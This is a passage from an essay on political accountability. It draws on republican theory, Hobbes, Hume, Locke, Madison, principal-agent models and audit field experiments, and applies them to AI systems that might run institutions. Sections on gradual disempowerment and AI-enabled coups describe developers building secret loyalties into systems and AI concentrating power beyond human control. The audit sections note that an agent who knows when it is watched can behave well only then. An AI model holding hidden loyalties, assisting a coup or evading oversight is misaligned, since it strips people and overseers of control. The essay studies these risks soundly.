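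Objections to unchecked power are usually best directed at the people behind the systems that governments and companies use today. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, attributes domination to the developers and deployers of AI systems in fields such as healthcare, because they make the important decisions and because the technology's opacity and wider social structures make those decisions hard to challenge. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, similarly says that relations between a person and a bot have so far been reducible to relations with the people who design or deploy it, although generative AI may change this. He is more cautious about chatbots here than in *Automatic Authorities*.

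A future AI that governed wisely and cared about people would still be their master. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, compares people under a friendly superintelligence to pets, which remain pets even when their owners are kind. Rost adds that people dominated by a ministry can use the usual republican remedy of restructuring its oversight or replacing its officials, but this would not help if the domination came from the gap in capability itself.

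Rost infers power from capability too quickly. A chess grandmaster does not dominate the beginner he is beating. An extremely capable system would dominate people only if it controlled something they needed, such as their payments or the police, and a legislature can decide what to put under its control. An AI that might someday seize the benefits office is a possible dominator, and should be feared in proportion to how likely the seizure is. It would become an actual dominator if the legislature gave it the office with no way of taking it back. Rost is right, however, that a formal power to override the system is not enough if nobody could use it in practice.

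### Lazar's argument for publicity

A state always interferes with people, so Pettit also needs a test for when it does so without dominating them. He calls it the "tough-luck test". If the government decides to build a prison near someone's home, she should have good reason to think that this was just bad luck under a fair system, and not necessarily a result of official hostility or indifference. She may refuse to believe it. But if she cannot find out how the government decides, it is hard to see what good reason she could have.

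Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, makes such knowledge a condition of rightful power. He starts from the premise behind his complaint about the contact-tracing apps, that good results are not enough. By power he means the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Those who hold power must also use it legitimately, which means within limits, by consistent rules that people can know in advance, and subject to challenge and removal. And they must have authority, which Lazar bases on authorisation, normally through democratic procedures. Power over others undermines their equality with the person who holds it, but they recover some of that equality if he holds the power with their permission and on their terms.

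The next premise, the publicity requirement, is that those who authorise power must be able to determine whether its holders have authority and use it legitimately. Lazar imagines a secret state that does good things, but whose citizens cannot possibly find out whether it follows proper procedures or has the right people in charge. He thinks it almost true by definition that such a state could be neither legitimate nor properly authorised. Its citizens could not hold it to account for breaches they could not detect. Authorisation also resembles consent, which is of doubtful value if a person does not know what she is consenting to. She must also be able to withdraw consent, which requires knowing whether it is still in force.

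In another of Lazar's examples, a town decides to appoint a thousand special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up somebody else's rubbish and says he is a constable. He is telling the truth but cannot prove it. Lazar concludes the town has failed to give him authority over you.

One could reply that the constable has authority and merely lacks a badge, and that the secret state can likewise be legitimate even if its citizens cannot know it. Lazar answers that equality depends partly on how people understand their relations, so if you cannot tell whether others are treating you as an equal, they are not. That seems too strong, because a teacher who marks fairly but never shows her marking has treated her pupils equally, even if none of them can be sure of it. His point about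 accountability is easier to defend. Even while she marks fairly, her pupils have no way to correct her if she stops.

The final premise is that people can tell whether power is legitimate only if someone can explain how its holders decide. Lazar requires only that the powerful be able to explain the decision system, if asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow, not that they explain every decision to every citizen. They owe this mainly to the political community as a whole, so it differs from the explanation one claimant needs for an appeal.

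There is reason to doubt this premise. An inspector's audit could show that a benefits system gets 1% of its decisions wrong without showing how it makes them, and a citizen might think that is enough. Lazar compares a person who follows her horoscope in everything, and by luck does very well, with another who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The second person governs her own life more fully. A community that relied on a successful but mysterious system would be like the first person. The comparison shows that understanding has some value, but not how many extra mistakes are worth accepting to gain it.

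Lazar allows several exceptions. People don't have to justify some personal choices to anyone, such as whom to befriend or give presents to. He mentions trust as another exception without explaining it. A sufficiently important goal can also override the requirement, as when legitimate rulers are set on something terrible and the only way to prevent it is to act without authority. Secrecy may be justified where openness would let people cheat the system or help an enemy in war, but it mainly limits who hears the explanation. An army that uses AI against an enemy should still explain its decisions in private to the representatives of its own citizens.

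Medicine is an exception. Most patients would take a drug that works better for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar accepts this because randomised trials can test the drug, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the same outcome. He thinks these conditions are often missing when institutions use algorithms to exercise power. For example, if a court keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that she will flee, nobody learns whether she would have fled.

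### If the results are good, what is missing?

Instrumentalists think nothing is missing when unchecked power is used well. Richard Arneson, whom Lazar cites for the view, argued in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) that people should choose a form of government by its results for their lives and rights. In his view, the claim to a vote is no objection, because a vote is a small share of power over other people, and nobody has a basic right to such power. Joseph Raz's service conception gives instrumentalists some support. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

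Suppose that the benefits system that wrongs 20,000 people a year is opaque, and that an office with clear rules and human officials would wrong 60,000. Even if an appeals body corrected 5,000 of the office's errors, 55,000 would remain. Choosing the office for its openness would therefore leave at least 35,000 more people a year without money they were owed. It would be hard to justify this to someone who lost her rent money by telling her that the office had preserved her standing as an equal.

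An instrumentalist can also explain why even a kindly master's power seems wrong. Nearly all real masters were cruel or might have become so, and a reader who imagines a kind one may still be reacting to that danger. Instrumentalists will usually want courts and elections, because unchecked rulers tend to rule badly. They disagree with Pettit and Lazar only about a ruler that could be relied on to govern well without these checks.

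David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that this confuses an expert with a boss. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that those people should therefore rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour ought to stop smoking, but she has no right to confiscate his cigarettes. Estlund thinks that political power needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, roughly every reasonable one, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

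An instrumentalist can try to fill the gap Estlund identifies in the argument. The smoker mainly harms himself, whereas voters who choose a worse benefits system harm other people. Estlund also allows that competence sometimes helps to create authority. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge of helping the injured after a plane crash, and a passenger must do as she says whether or not he agrees. He also thinks democracy's authority depends partly on its tending to decide better than chance. A machine with a long record that anyone could check might reduce the disagreement about expertise, but people would still disagree about what counts as a good record, for example whether it is worse to refuse an honest claimant or to pay a dishonest one.

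The political scientist Robert Dahl focused on that sort of disagreement in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He used "guardianship" for the idea, familiar from Plato, that a specially qualified minority should govern. Guardians would need to know which ends are good, be inclined to pursue them, and have the technical knowledge to achieve them. Dahl argued that nobody has knowledge of ends comparable to a science, and that technical experts are not specially qualified to weigh one end against another. Suppose one policy will certainly save 100 lives, while another has an even chance of saving 250 or none. An expert can calculate that the second saves 125 on average, but no calculation settles whether a country should take the gamble.

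Dahl added that power would corrupt the guardians, and that their subjects would lose the chance to develop by governing themselves. The first objection would not apply to an incorruptible machine, and much of his argument about knowledge would not apply to one that knew which ends were good. But people would need some way to tell that they had such a machine. They would also still lose the practice of making their own decisions, even if the machine made them all perfectly.

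Dahl saw no conflict between democracy and letting experts make decisions, as long as the people keep final control over the important ones. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, but the patient chose the operation and can find another surgeon. A country could therefore let an AI system run its benefits office and still govern itself, if it could take the office back. After twenty years, it might still have the legal right to do so but be unable to, because it no longer had staff who knew how to assess a claim.

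## Does accountability need rough equality of strength?

A country may have the legal right to take back its benefits office but no longer have the means. On one old view, this lack of strength makes accountability impossible, because the strong restrain themselves only towards people who could hurt them. If that is true, no procedure can preserve accountability once the gap in strength between a controlling system and the people it governs is wide enough.

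### Can the weakest still hurt the strongest?

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), held that people are nearly equal by nature, because the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He thought they were even closer in mental ability, because prudence comes from experience, and people who spend the same time on the same things gain it equally. He also took the fact that nearly everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom, perhaps as a joke, as a sign that the shares are equal. Since nobody is strong enough to be safe, he argued, everyone has a reason to give up the freedom to attack others if the others do the same.

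Hobbes did not want rulers to be accountable. In his theory, people agree with one another to obey a sovereign, who promises them nothing and whom they may not punish. But he identified a motive for restraint that applies to anyone whom others can hurt, including kings, and a controlling system might escape it. A knife can kill a king but not an AI system with copies in several data centres. A benefits system that makes 2,000,000 decisions a year handles about 5,500 cases a day, which would take an official who assesses ten a day more than two years, so the system gains experience much faster. Surveillance also makes plots harder to keep secret, which leaves people with what Hobbes called confederacy, or joining forces against the system.

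### Hume's inferior creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were of such "inferior strength, both of body and mind" that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain us. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and would keep their possessions only by our permission.

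Hume regarded justice as a set of conventions that people keep up because they are useful when goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately selfish. Here he added that the parties must also be roughly equal in power, since someone who loses nothing by taking what he wants has no use for rules against it. The creatures could still understand that someone had wronged them and could complain about it. By Bovens's definition, they might have information and even debate, but they could not impose sanctions.

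Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, discusses the main objections to Hume's test. Martha Nussbaum objects that it excludes people with disabilities, as well as women and animals. Brian Barry points out that humans would fail it if they met a species with advanced technology, and says that on Hume's view justice would then lapse even between humans. This second claim is doubtful, because humans would still be roughly equal to each other and would still find rules useful. Simon Hope replies that Hume, by writing of another "species", ruled out so large a gap between human beings, who depend on one another. That may answer Nussbaum's point about people with disabilities, but it does not help if the stronger party is a machine.

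In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier (1980) thinks Hume had relations between men and women in mind. She observes that children have rights under laws they had no part in making, so people too weak to join a bargain may still benefit from it. She suggests that, on the most charitable reading, Hume means the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to cover them, which is much more plausible than the claim that nobody owes them justice.

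Hume's own historical example supports Baier's reading. He wrote that Europeans, tempted to imagine this kind of gap between themselves and the Indians, threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. Zagorac gives other reasons for thinking humanity a poor substitute. People feel for distant strangers but mostly help those close to them, and Hume usually treats kindness as praiseworthy but not a duty. Relying on humanity also leaves the inequality in place and lets the stronger party decide which of the weaker party's interests count. In Michael Ridge's example, a spaceship's crew find rational beings whose planet faces ecological disaster. The beings understand the danger and refuse to leave, but the crew move them anyway, convinced that this is for the good.

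Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is good evidence that the strong sometimes make real sacrifices for the weak. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost the country nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. Yet when Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it granted £20 million to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of those people had to keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices". Nobody in Parliament had to answer to them, and they received humanity, in Hume's sense, on terms that other people chose.

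Weakness does not always have this result. A small child is about as weak as Hume's creatures, but a teacher who beats her may lose his job, because her parents can complain and a court can act. Accountability therefore requires somebody who is a match for the controlling system and will act for the governed, even if the governed are not a match for it themselves.

### One man with 100,000

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke warned that people who create such a protector may endanger themselves. A man on his own usually lacks the force to defend himself or punish an offender, even when he is in the right, so people unite and put their combined strength behind a government. If the ruler may use that strength as he pleases, they have "disarmed themselves, and armed him". Locke thought a person worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under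 that of 100,000 single men, because the commander's force is 100,000 times greater and nobody can be sure that his will is better than anyone else's.

One man who commands 100,000 others is more dangerous than 100,000 separate men because he can coordinate them. Separate men want different things, and a person attacked by one of them can fight back on equal terms or look for help among the rest. When one man commands them all, a single bad decision sends all of them against him at once, and no one is left to help. A controlling system with great reach has the same effect when it replaces many local offices.

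Locke wanted governments to rule by settled, published laws. He also wanted the lawmakers to disperse after making the laws and live under them, while others carried them out. If the legislature betrayed its trust, the people could remove it, and he held that they could never give this right away. They can, however, lose the force to exercise it. In Locke's comparison, the people are saved by the commander's need for his 100,000 men to obey him, though Locke leaves this unsaid. The commander himself has only the strength of one man, and the others might refuse to lend him theirs.

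### Resisting together

A refusal usually works only if enough people join in. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights against a government as a coordination problem among citizens. He argues that democracy is stable only if the limits on officials are self-enforcing, meaning that respecting them is in officials' own interest. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, starts from a society of one sovereign and two citizens.

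A game with two groups and illustrative numbers shows the idea. A ruler tries to take 2 from each group, and a group loses 1 by resisting. If both resist, he gives up, and each loses only that 1. If only one resists, he takes the 2 anyway, so that group loses 3.

| | B resists | B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses 2 |
| **A stays quiet** | A loses 2, B loses 3 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

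This game has two equilibria, situations in which neither group could do better by changing its behaviour alone. If both groups are resisting, one that stopped would lose 2 instead of 1. If both are quiet, one that began to resist would lose 3 instead of 2. The same people under the same ruler may therefore keep their property or lose it, depending on what each group expects of the other. If A thinks that B will resist with probability *p*, A loses an average of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3, or 3 − 2*p*, by resisting. A loses 2 for certain by staying quiet, so it does better by resisting only if *p* is more than a half.

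Now suppose the ruler punishes each resister by a further amount *f*, even when both resist. If *f* is 0.5, each group loses 1.5 when both resist, which is still better than losing 2, but A needs to be more than 75% sure that B will resist before it joins in. If *f* is greater than 1, resisting together is no longer an equilibrium. With an *f* of 1.5, for example, each group loses 2.5 when both resist, and either could reduce its loss to 2 by staying quiet. Each group will therefore stay quiet even if it is certain that the other will resist.

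A ruler may be unable to punish people who have just beaten him. Ertürk (2019) argues in *Elite Collective Agency and the State* that the credibility of a state's threats depends on how hard they are to carry out, and that elites can control this difficulty if they act together. A king can jail one rebellious duke more easily than all his dukes at once. Software could weaken this protection. A payment system that cuts off anyone whom cameras identify at a protest can punish a million people almost as easily as one, and can do so on the first evening, before the protest has had time to succeed.

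A ruler can also divide the groups. If he takes only from A, B would lose 1 by helping and nothing by staying out, so B has a reason to help only if it expects him to take from it later. Having many groups creates a different problem. Suppose there are 100 groups and the ruler gives in when at least 60 resist. If all 100 are resisting, any one of them could go home and avoid its loss, and the resistance would still succeed. Confidence that the others will resist, which gave each group a reason to join when there were only two, now gives each a reason to stay home.

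Citizens also need to know that others will react to the same abuse. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe law as a common standard for this purpose. In their model, ordinary people punish offenders themselves, for example by refusing to cooperate with them, and use the law to judge which acts deserve punishment. The law can serve this purpose only if it is, among other things, stable, open and clear.

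An opaque controlling system would undermine this kind of coordination. If the system calculates each claimant's payment individually and does not publish the calculations, two claimants cannot easily tell whether it has wronged either of them, let alone agree on when to resist. People who are numerous enough to impose a sanction may therefore be unable to do so because they cannot see or understand what the system is doing.

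### What rulers need from other people

People can also restrain a ruler by controlling something he needs. Charles I governed England without a parliament for eleven years, but had to call one in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a force of mutinous soldiers seized Berlin, and the army command would not fight them. But civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. His government collapsed within a week.

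The people a ruler needs most may be few. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, holds that a ruler's key bargain is with the active supporters who help him defeat his rivals, not with the general population. They will not fight for him if they expect him to cheat them after he wins, as he will be tempted to do. To recruit them, he therefore needs a court or council where they can find out that he has cheated one of them and turn on him together. This is a form of accountability, but ordinary people benefit only if the supporters take up their complaints, as King John's twenty-five barons were supposed to do.

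Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government no longer needs its taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and argued in 2011 that oil had not made them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. The dispute is not over, but their reply fits the theory well, since oil should free a government from its taxpayers only when the government gets the money. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already democratic when it found oil.

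### If machines did the work

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. If AI systems become cheaper and better at the work, firms and governments will replace people one task at a time, with a sensible reason each time, so people could lose influence without any machine rebelling. A state that gets its revenue from automated firms and its security from automated forces has less practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. The losses can also reinforce one another, since firms that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that further reduce people's influence.

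Pensioners look like a counterexample. They provide little labour and hardly any soldiers, and they cost the state a great deal, yet elected governments are often afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. This shows that a group can have influence without being useful to the state, but not that everyone could. If a government today stopped counting pensioners' votes, it would face objections from workers and soldiers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A fully automated state would not need those workers and soldiers, so it could ignore their objections.

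*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. Today, anyone who wants to seize power has to persuade many soldiers and officials to help, or at least stand aside. A head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army later adopts, or keep for itself the systems that are best at planning and hacking. The report recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, that outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. An AI system that refused an illegal order would restore the check that Berlin's civil servants provided. But whoever can retrain the system can remove its refusal, which no one could do to civil servants who made up their own minds.

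Almost everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including some of today's elites and the staff of AI companies that fall behind, but they might still fail to unite against it. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that people may not notice in time, especially if they rely on biased AI systems to follow events, that a war or mass unemployment may distract them, and that AI profits could buy off many of the elites. Any of these could prevent people from coordinating. People who have not noticed a threat will not expect others to resist it, and a group that has been paid enough will prefer to stay quiet.

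Qureshi also doubted that Americans would give up voting rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar does not expect them to lose the vote. She imagines elections in which parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to select the candidates, who then compete to offer the most generous state payments. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and what to invest in, and the voters, who are getting richer, see little reason to complain. This is plausible as a story, but it depends on AI doing almost all valuable work. Hadshar said that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at the level it had reached when she spoke.

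The argument is weaker if the machines still need people. A ruler with robot soldiers would need chips, electricity, engineers and probably foreign suppliers. This would preserve some leverage, but mostly for the engineers and suppliers. As in Myerson's theory, the ruler would still have to keep his promises to his active supporters, but there would be fewer supporters, and the rest of the population would have less to bargain with.

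### Dividing the strong

James Madison proposed to protect the weak by setting the strong against one another. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), written in defence of the proposed American constitution, he called dependence on the people the primary control on government, but thought experience had shown that further precautions were needed. He wanted each branch of government to have the legal means to resist the others, and its members to have personal motives for doing so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he favoured splitting it into two chambers. The state governments would also check the federal one. Under this arrangement a citizen need not be able to coerce a ministry, as long as a court can and the ministry cannot coerce the court.

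The arrangement fails if the branches have reasons to work together. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians' ambitions follow their party more than their branch, so Congress does much less to restrain a president of its own party. A shared AI system could do more damage, because if legislators, judges and ministers all took its advice, one hidden loyalty could affect every branch without any change to the constitution. Hadshar wants the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists to have the best AI, as well as the executive. Internationally, she prefers a body that contracts with several competing developers, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, to a single institution that does all the development. But several AI systems might not check one another.

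*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) extends the separation of powers to AI. It treats some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among all four. It claims that these systems make important decisions with little human involvement, not that they are conscious or should be legal persons.

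Madison's scheme works because a senator wants to keep her office and resents anyone who takes over its powers. It is unclear what would give an AI system, as a fourth actor, a comparable motive. Counting the system as a separate actor might also help the company that trained it avoid blame.

Madison relied on armed citizens as well as the constitution. In *Federalist* No. 46 he reckoned that if the federal government turned its army on the people, its soldiers would face a militia of nearly half a million. The army itself could have at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, because he thought no country could support a standing army larger than a hundredth of its population. He was probably too optimistic about the militia, but he was right that population limits the size of an army, since soldiers are drawn from the population and other people have to feed them. An army of machines would be limited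 by factories and electricity instead, and a government with enough of both could have more fighters than citizens.

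## How can people control someone who knows more than they do?

Voters can dismiss a president who commands far more force than they do, and a homeowner can refuse to pay a builder who is much stronger than she is. They don't need to match the strength of the person they are controlling, but they do need to know when to use their power. The person doing the work usually knows more about it than the person judging it.

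Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants something done and an agent with aims of his own does it for her. Economists speak of hidden action when the principal cannot see what the agent does. A homeowner, for example, cannot tell how much cement the builder used once he has covered the foundations. They speak of hidden knowledge when the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, such as how soft the ground is. The homeowner could then watch the builder dig all day without learning whether the house needed such deep foundations. A soil report would close this gap in sight, but a gap in understanding would remain if she could not interpret the report.

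Elections involve both problems. *Dynamic Political Agency with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Berliant and Duggan, 2008) presents a model in which voters cannot observe what an officeholder does and do not know what type of politician he is. A company can motivate its sales staff by paying them a commission, but voters can only keep an official or remove him.

### Judging by results

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, worked out how much voters can achieve by threatening to vote a politician out. His voters ignore campaign promises, because nothing makes a politician keep them, and judge the officeholder only by how well they themselves have fared. The officeholder learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. The result for voters is his effort multiplied by the conditions. They see only that result, so they cannot tell a lazy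 government from an unlucky one. They set a standard for the result and re-elect anyone who meets it.

Suppose that conditions are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that the officeholder will put in at most 0.8 units of effort to keep his office. If the voters demand a result of 0.4, he needs 0.4 units of effort in perfect conditions and 0.8 units when conditions are at 0.5. Below 0.5, he does nothing and accepts defeat. The voters therefore get 0.4 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.2. An easier or harder standard can lower that average. He meets a standard of 0.2 three-quarters of the time and a standard of 0.6 only a quarter of the time, so the average in both cases is 0.15.

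With the best possible standard, these voters get 0.2 on average. If they could see the conditions, they could demand 0.8 units of effort every time and would get 0.4 on average. Not knowing the conditions therefore halves what they get, and the officeholder benefits by working less.

Voters can judge an officeholder's results without understanding how the officeholder produced them, which is the method's great advantage. A beginner who hires a grandmaster to play chess for him can count the wins. The method can therefore work despite a wide gap in understanding, as long as people can recognise a good result. Setting a standard won't help a benefits claimant who cannot tell whether her payment is correct, because she won't know whether the standard has been met.

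The person being controlled must also have reason to fear dismissal. In Ferejohn's model, voters can demand more when the office is more valuable, but less when there are only two parties, because a party that loses can expect to return before long. Challengers matter only because they are available to take over. If a government no longer has anyone who could run its benefits office without the software, the software's operator has no challenger and no reason to fear ministers' threats to replace the software.

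Ferejohn assumed that all politicians are alike, so voters lose nothing by replacing one with another. In *A Retrospective Voting Model With Heterogeneous Politicians* (Reed, 1994), politicians differ, and voters usually have to trade off getting the best work out of a given politician against keeping the best politicians. Voters who think their mayor is unusually able will want to keep him after a bad year, and if he knows this, he can relax. A fixed standard isn't necessarily best either, because the best incentives change over a career, according to Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos. Politicians are most vulnerable and work hardest in their first term, and they become more secure after performing well. That may be reasonable for a politician, who will eventually retire. It would be riskier for a controlling system that never retires, because a long good record would gradually weaken voters'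 control over it.

In Ferejohn's model, voters lose all control over an officeholder if they judge him only by what they receive themselves. If three districts each demand 5 and he needs the support of two, he pays two and ignores the third. The third can take another district's place by asking for 4, which gives that district a reason to ask for 3. The bidding continues until all three ask for nothing. Ferejohn's remedy is for everyone to vote on the total, such as the growth of the whole economy. This restores control, but someone has to measure the total. A claimant sees only her own payment, so she cannot vote on the agency's error rate unless somebody has counted the errors.

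### Patrols and alarms

Legislators also face agencies that know more than they do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the United States Congress can supervise federal agencies. In "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, for instance by holding hearings or sending investigators. In "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and to complain to the agency, a court or Congress itself, and then acts mainly when somebody complains. The paper argues that the many political scientists who used to accuse Congress of neglecting supervision were looking for the wrong kind.

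They argued that politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. Patrols use up time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong and can easily miss the violations that voters care about. With alarms, other people do most of the watching, and a member of Congress who helps an angry constituent gets the credit.

Alarms also work well despite a gap in reach. A benefits system that makes two million decisions a year affects up to two million people who know their own circumstances and have a reason to complain. No inspectorate could employ so many. But an alarm, like an appeal, works only if people can recognise that they have been wronged. Well-organised groups are also better at raising the alarm than isolated people, so a legislature that waits for complaints may hear far more from drug companies than from patients.

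Somebody then has to respond to the complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know a lot about the procedures for controlling agencies but much less about when individual legislators decide to step in. A legislator may also be unable to tell whether a complaint is true. Some scholars assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead the legislature, while others assume that oversight is enough to stop them. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) address this disagreement in *Learning from Oversight* and examine what legislators can learn from complaints. A complaint should persuade legislators more if the person making it shares their aims or would be penalized for lying. They learn very little from a drug company that complains about every adverse decision by a regulator.

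A patrol can find wrongs that the victims know nothing about, because the inspector chooses what to look at. But it will find only the wrongs that the inspector can recognise.

### What if the inspector does not recognise the abuse?

Suppose an official can gain *G* by abusing his position. An auditor examines his work with probability *p* and, if she does, recognises the abuse with probability *q*. If she catches him, he gives back *G* and pays a penalty of *F*. His average gain from the abuse is therefore (1 − *pq*)*G* − *pqF*, which is zero or negative when *pq* is at least *G*/(*G* + *F*).

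If *G* is 10 and *F* is 90, *pq* must be at least 0.10. An auditor who recognises half of the abuses she examines can achieve this by examining a fifth of the cases, while one who recognises a tenth has to examine every case. An auditor who recognises only 5% cannot deter abuse even by examining every case, because the official still gains an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5.

| Chance that an audit recognises the abuse (*q*) | Share of cases to audit if *F* is 90 | Smallest *F* that works if auditors examine every case |
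|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 40 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 90 |
| 0.05 | impossible | 190 |
| 0 | impossible | no penalty is enough |

Once auditors are examining everything, a bigger audit budget helps only if it makes them better at recognising abuse. Training might do that, and so might access to internal documents or methods that make work easier to check than to do. The government can also raise the penalty to 190 or reduce the possible gain. For example, if a second official had to approve large payments, so that the most anyone could steal was 4.7, even an auditor with a *q* of 0.05 could make the theft unprofitable.

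Several poor auditors can make up for one another if they miss things through tiredness or bad luck. If three of them examine the same case and each has an independent 5% chance of recognising the abuse, the chance that at least one does is about 14%, which is enough. But if none of them knows what the abuse looks like, the third will miss it for the same reason as the first.

Heavier penalties also fall on innocent people whom auditors wrongly accuse. Suppose the auditor recognises 5% of abuses but wrongly accuses 2% of honest officials. An honest official now expects to pay 0.02*F*, which makes honesty less attractive, and the penalty needed to deter abuse rises from 190 to about 317. If the auditor accuses honest and dishonest officials equally often, no penalty will deter abuse, because honesty gives no protection.

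The calculation applies only to people who know they are doing wrong and think about the consequences. The threat of a penalty cannot stop an agency from making an error it has not noticed, though a large penalty may give it a reason to look for errors. The calculation also requires that the official cannot tell when the auditor is watching, because otherwise he could behave well only at those times.

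### Village roads in Indonesia

Auditors can also take bribes, so where corruption is common, more audits may move money from one official to another without reducing corruption. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits reduce corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. It could steal by claiming for gravel that never arrived, or for the wages of people who had worked unpaid.

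Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. Olken chose some subdistricts at random. Before construction began, villages there learned that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. When the roads were finished, his engineers dug sample holes to measure the materials, asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. He also had four short test roads built to measure how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

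In villages with the ordinary risk of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. The size of the drop depends somewhat on the statistical method, and one method gives only about 5 percentage points for the roads alone, which could be due to chance. When Olken included the walls and drains that villages built alongside the roads, the drop stayed close to 9 points with every method.

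Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing although *p* was 1, so *q* or *F* must have been too low, and Olken's evidence suggests that both were. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most of these concerned procedure, such as missing receipts or a failure to invite proper bids. Villages with better paperwork did have less money missing, but a missing receipt does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Olken estimated that audits brought missing spending down to about 6% where the village head was due for re-election within two years. The auditors were no better in those villages, but a head who was caught could lose his job.

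Some officials seem to have switched to a benefit that the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones. Olken acknowledges that they may have been more reliable workers, but relatives of village officials also tended to get the better-paid jobs, which looks more like favouritism.

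Olken tested public participation in the same villages. The team already had to explain its spending at open meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decided whom to invite. Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed in some villages, and in others he added an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, and people were more likely to raise suspicions of corruption. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

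In villages that received only the invitations, villagers protected their own wages, and the share missing fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but theft of materials did not fall. Theft of materials was no harder to see, since villagers' suspicions matched inflated prices for materials better than they matched missing wages. Villagers seem to have lacked a motive more than information, because a worker who exposed the theft of his wages might get them back, while one who exposed the theft of gravel would get only a small share of a better road.

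The comment forms had a modest effect on the meetings. They made a serious response to corruption more likely, such as demanding the money back or calling in outside auditors, but they did not make people more likely to raise the subject than the invitations alone did. Olken thinks villagers became more willing to support a critic once they knew that many others agreed with him, which fits Weingast's account of resistance as a coordination problem. The forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out and the village government could not steer them towards its supporters.

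### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has tried audits on a much larger scale. In 2003 its comptroller's office began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. The auditors are well paid, win their jobs through a competitive examination and work in teams, all of which makes them harder to bribe. Their reports are posted online and sent to the bodies that can prosecute.

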